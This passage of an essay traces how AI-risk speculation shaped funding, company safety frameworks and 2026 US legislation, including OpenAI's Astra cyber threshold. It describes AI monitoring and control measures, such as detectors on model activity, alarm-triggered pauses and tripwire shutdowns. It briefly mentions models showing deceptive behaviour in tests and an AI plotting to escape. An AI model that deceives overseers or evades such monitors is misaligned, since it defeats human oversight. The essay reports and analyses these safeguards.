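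They disagree about whether those measures would be enough. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research. The proposal also called for more transparency and for spreading power more widely among companies and countries, which Narayanan and Kapoor could support for their own reasons. Slowing research, however, would be costly if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

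Mowshowitz wants plans that work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's rule. But he had not seen any plan that would make a superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well, and concluded that people need more time. A network of early-warning systems that takes three years to build would not help if superintelligence is built in one. A three-year pause would allow time to finish the network, but if the forecasters' dates are too early, it would also delay any benefits of the technology by three years.

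## Documents and community studies: how the speculation entered real plans

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Until then, most people planning for superintelligence had worked outside the field. Over the next 18 years their scenarios reached foundation budgets, AI companies' safety rules and bills before the US Congress. Letters, grant records and company announcements document some of the steps, but they rarely show how much earlier arguments influenced a particular decision.

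### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then the society's president, chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, none of them from the Singularity Institute. The participants exchanged views for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), Horvitz and Selman warned against making too much of the parallel. The biologists had faced sudden advances and a recent moratorium on some of their research, whereas AI researchers called the pace of their own field somewhat disappointing.

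One group of panelists was sceptical of the intelligence explosion, the singularity and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. It proposed telling people about the "low likelihood" of such outcomes and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But some panelists wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better, partly to learn how likely one was. It is hard to see how panelists could know that something was unlikely before agreeing on what it was. The chairs' interim report gives no argument for the low likelihood, so it is evidence only of what leading researchers believed in 2009.

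The panelists who studied nearer problems did better. Without relying on a theory of superintelligence, they warned that criminals or hostile governments might one day use machine learning to make computer viruses and worms more dangerous. They knew of no such attempts, but recommended research on defences before any occurred. Hacking later became the first danger for which OpenAI placed a model in its highest risk category.

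In *Intelligence Explosion*, an undated set of slides, Selman recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. He wrote that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced the long-term project of that name back to the panel.

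### A funder changes his mind

Holden Karnofsky's change of mind is the best-documented case of these arguments altering a large budget. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, and met supporters of the Singularity Institute. GiveWell (2010) wrote on its blog that it was a shame many people laughed off the risks of AI, but it did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

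Two years later, Karnofsky gave his reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He imagined that the institute had built a superintelligence with a "Friendly" goal, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. Some of the institute's work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before anyone used the Internet. If his two estimates are independent, they imply a less than 1% chance that the institute's theory is both relevant and successful.

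His most original objection was that the institute assumed AGI would be an agent, when he thought programmers could build it as a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought AGI could likewise calculate which action best served some aim, then explain the calculation instead of carrying out the action. Such a machine, he thought, would have no motive to deceive anyone. He complained that the institute's assumption encouraged people to build the more dangerous kind.

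Drexler's later proposal for AI services resembles this one and has the same weakness, since anyone who has the tool can add an instruction to act. Karnofsky had already answered this objection by saying that a programmer reckless enough to do so for power would not bother with a theory of friendliness either, and that the remedy was to stop such people. He did not foresee that well-known companies would sell agents as ordinary products.

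Karnofsky also doubted the institute itself. It had few impressive endorsements, and in 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, and noted that the institute's most prominent people did too. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or had not yet been clearly answered in writing. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he said the organisation was already making comprehensive changes.

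Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had gone from sceptic to advocate. By then he had helped to create Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains that the silence of experts had been his main puzzle. In 2012 he assumed that computer scientists had strong arguments against the institute and weren't bothering to publish them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in AI and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no concrete reasons to dismiss it.

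Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the following year. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, it received a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed that aligning machines with human values was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher make the argument about tools that he had made. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

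Suppose someone is 70% sure that experts have a strong counterargument to Bostrom's argument. If they have one, there is a 20% chance that nobody produces it in reply to a famous book. If they don't, there is a 90% chance that nobody produces anything that looks like one. Continued silence then lowers the 70% to about 34%. This large change removes a reason to distrust Bostrom's argument but doesn't change how well each of its steps is supported.

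Karnofsky also had technical reasons. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning made it very hard to show how a program had reached its answer. These reasons bear directly on his 2012 objection and have held up better than it has. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky announced a larger "bet" on this cause for 2016 than on Open Philanthropy's other areas.

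### A book, a letter and ten million dollars

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wanted to overturn what he called the null hypothesis, that people need not take the future risks of AI seriously yet. Brundage, reviewing the book in 2015, thought he had demolished it. Many newspaper critics had listed what existing AI could not do, which missed Bostrom's point that keeping highly intelligent machines safe is hard enough to justify serious research now, even if such machines are decades away. But Brundage found few concrete suggestions in the book. Bostrom recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which is hard to disagree with, but he said little about which technologies he meant or how to do this. He wanted AI projects to collaborate, but did not explain how to get competing companies to invest in one another. None of his better ideas for controlling a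 superintelligence was developed enough to use soon.

Research funding still came quickly. By 11 January 2015, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed a letter calling for work on making AI robust and beneficial, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies risks to human survival. Thousands more signed later. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, hosts it on its website as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories include Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Hibbard, who had disagreed with one another for years, and at least eight of the 25 members of the AAAI panel, including both chairs.

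They could all sign the letter because its demands were so modest. It doesn't mention superintelligence, and its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It cites the AAAI panel as one of the efforts that grew out of such concerns but leaves out the panel's scepticism. Karnofsky said he did not read the letter as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said he gave $10 million for research because so many leading researchers had called AI safety important. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that the Future of Life Institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of that, according to Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk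 Reduction*. One team, at MIRI, would study how to keep the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Others would study AI's economic effects, human control of weapons, and ways for AI to explain its decisions. Members of the AAAI panel, including Manuela Veloso and Tom Dietterich, also received grants. Brundage adds that $1.5 million of Musk's gift was to help fund a centre led by Bostrom.

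The speculation had clearly influenced real budgets, but researchers could take the funding without believing the speculation. Someone who considered an intelligence explosion absurd could still want a machine to detect unfamiliar situations, which was the subject of Dietterich's project.

### A threshold in place of a date

Brundage had wanted more concrete suggestions from Bostrom's book, and the if-then commitment is an attempt to supply one. Karnofsky explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability. In a second paper that year, Karnofsky (2024) included a promise to delay deployment if necessary. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2060 can both agree to this, because the commitment depends on what a model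 can do, not on a date. If the capability never appears, the developer never has to pay for the safeguards.

Planners still need some idea of how fast AI is improving. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs six months to build the safeguards. A model could pass the warning level just after a test, so that level must be nine months of progress below the dangerous one. If ability doubles every year, it will grow by a factor of about 1.7 in that time, and the company can set the warning at 59% of the dangerous level. If ability doubles every four months, it will grow by a factor of nearly five, and the company must set the warning at 21%. If the company underestimates the speed, it will set the warning too high and may not finish the safeguards in time.

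OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, sets rules for two levels. At the "High" level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At the "Critical" level, it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches it if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them, at every level of severity and without human help. A model also reaches it if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from beginning to end. Testers can look for these abilities, but the definition contains no number, so someone still has to decide how many systems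 count as "many" and how well defended they must be.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor everything Astra did as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to deploy. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model to do so.

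This is strong evidence that a written threshold can change what a company does, at least for a few weeks. It is weaker evidence that the threshold alone was responsible, because OpenAI also blamed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which Astra had played no part. Reaching the threshold didn't stop Astra for good. The commitment called for a set of safeguards at that point, and OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

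### Who decides that a model has crossed it

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people who decide whether to delay a product therefore run the company that would lose money from the delay. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework again.

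Outside assessors have gained some access to AI companies and can show that a company has missed a danger, but they cannot order it to stop. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes bringing four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, into the company to examine its models and safeguards. In December the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had broken into its toughest simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start, but the institute thought the result supported the Critical rating.

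The law has begun to add some pressure. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards at every stage from research to release, so the company no longer focuses only on release.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people keep moving the threshold for pausing AI development. The post suggests that in 2020 a cautious person might have promised to support a pause if models began to show what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done so, and the post therefore calls for a pause now. Nobody actually made this promise, so nobody broke it. It was also very loose, since a chatbot telling a small lie in a test would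 have triggered the same pause as a machine plotting to escape. But the post has a point about timing, because people who set a threshold after seeing the latest model will be tempted to put it just above what that model can do.

### Washington in 2026

Politicians took up the word "superintelligence" before they agreed on what to do about it. On 14 September 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Less than three weeks later, he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind "guardrails" so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). But on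 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*).

Trump had changed his tone more than his policy. The name of the task force is not evidence that he had accepted the arguments of Bostrom or Yudkowsky, since a government can worry that a rival will build superintelligence first without being concerned about the dangers of the technology itself.

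Members of Congress have proposed going further. The newsletter Transformer compared three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
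| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow |

These proposals would give a public body the final decision that companies now make. The SAFE AI Act's limit on growth also addresses the old question of takeoff speed, because it could give people more time to study one system before the next arrives. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, after the date by which the *AI 2027* group expects an AI that outperforms the best human researchers.

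The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). Banning precursors may outlaw products that millions of people already use, but a law that applies only once a superintelligence exists may come too late to enforce. Casar has since called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority. Building better AI is the crucial step in Good's 1965 argument, but AI already helps write the code for its successors, so legislators would have to decide how much of this help to allow.

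None of these proposals is law. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that strong legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

### Old words in new policies

Ideas similar to these policies are easy to find in old conversations, but it is harder to show that the policies drew on them. In a conversation with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the Singularity Institute, suggested developing "tripwires", hidden automatic mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it behaved unexpectedly. Thirteen years later, Karnofsky wrote about "tripwire capabilities" that should trigger safeguards. Despite the shared word, the ideas differ. Tallinn wanted to catch a machine misbehaving, whereas Karnofsky wanted to know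 when a machine could do something dangerous, however well it behaved.

OpenAI's 2026 monitoring system is closer to Tallinn's proposal. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which can alert staff. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a critical alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In its announcements, OpenAI justifies these measures with test results and the Hugging Face incident, and doesn't mention Tallinn. Engineers have long fitted dangerous machinery with automatic alarms, and could easily have thought of one for AI without his proposal.

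The evidence for Karnofsky's case is much better. He said what he believed in 2012, named the book and the conference that changed his mind, and described the effect on his organisation's spending. His account relies partly on memory, but he had published his earlier opinions at the time. Musk named the open letter as his reason for giving. No comparable statement connects the 1999 charter, in which Yudkowsky hoped to recruit "Internet tycoons", with Musk's gift 16 years later, even though MIRI received some of the money.

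### Studies of the community

Several scholars have studied the community behind these ideas, and some see its success as a problem in itself. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked at research institutes on existential risk, criticised the field's methods in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They analysed the field's main texts and argued that most took a "techno-utopian" approach, which combined transhumanism with the views that more total well-being is always better and that the distant future matters most.

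Grba (2025) explains in *Insidious Imaginaries* that Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, alongside human extinction. By that definition, a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence might itself be a catastrophe, though someone who cares only about preventing extinction could consider it a success. A planner who borrows a probability of "existential catastrophe" without checking the definition might therefore count a ban meant to prevent catastrophe as a catastrophe itself.

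Cremer and Kemp also objected that most scholars in the field were white men from rich Western countries, and that the field dismissed proposals to stop dangerous technologies as unrealistic. In a post about the paper, they reported that senior colleagues had privately worried about losing funding if they criticised the movement's central figures. This is a serious charge, but it rests on their account of private conversations. The complaint about stopping technologies is now out of date, since MIRI wants a halt to AI development and more than 134,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

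In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied how the AI safety community produces knowledge through web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another, so that the community recruits people, teaches them which questions matter and then rewards their answers. This raises the worry that the community judges its own work, as when the *AI 2027* team graded its own forecasts. Physicists and doctors also train and reward their successors. The practice becomes a problem when outsiders cannot check the results, and outsiders have checked some of the AI safety community's results, including the experiment on reward-seeking.

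In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once belonged to the movement, went back further. They traced the shared history of the seven ideologies in the acronym, from transhumanism and Extropianism to effective altruism and longtermism, and argued that the drive to build AGI has roots in the twentieth-century eugenics movement. Some of the evidence comes from the Extropians list, where Bostrom, then a student, posted a racist message about intelligence in 1996. He apologised in 2023, but Grba considers the apology inadequate because Bostrom did not clearly withdraw the central claim.

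The writer Ozy Brennan replied in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) that the label lumps together people who disagree about important things. The lists support this, since Hanson, More and Yudkowsky spent years disputing whether there would be a singularity at all. Gebru and Torres also argued, independently of where anyone's ideas came from, that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but nobody can specify a complete test for a machine that is supposed to do everything. This is a real difficulty for the company frameworks, which have to measure dangerous abilities one at a time.

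Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar, published the broadest and least careful of these studies, a survey of other people's writing with no new data. He connected speculation about AI with science fiction, religion, dubious scholarship and business interests, and repeated a suggestion that readers could replace "superintelligence" with "magic" or "deity" in such stories without changing their meaning. Carrico had drawn a similar comparison in 2007, and neither is a good test of whether superintelligence is possible. Grba also wrote that Bostrom never explains how superintelligence would emerge, but Brundage describes several chapters in which Bostrom does so, through AI, brain emulation, genetic enhancement and other routes. A critic may still find the explanation weak.

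Grba is more persuasive on who benefits. He observed that leading AI companies warn about dangerous AGI and then propose that only companies with strong internal controls, meaning themselves, should be allowed to build it. Regulators should therefore be wary of a licensing system designed by the companies it would license. Self-interest doesn't make the companies' warnings false, however, and OpenAI's pause in training suggests that it was willing to give something up to act on its own warning.

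The community's defenders can make the same mistake as its critics. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sorted doubts about the danger by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes from the start that the doubters are mistaken. They answered the sceptics' argument that a catastrophe would require many separate conditions by saying that AI is already harmful. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the later conditions would be met.

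These studies can't settle whether superintelligence is possible or dangerous, because an idea's origin does not determine its truth. A calculation of signal speeds in a computer is equally good whether its author learned it at a university or on the Extropians list. Origins matter more when planners have to trust an estimate they can't check. Suppose ten forecasters read the same forums and use the same data, so that the correlation between their errors is 0.8. Averaging their forecasts is then only as accurate as averaging 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent ones. A government that consults all ten learns little more than it would from one, and would do better to find another forecaster who has independent reasons for disagreeing with them.
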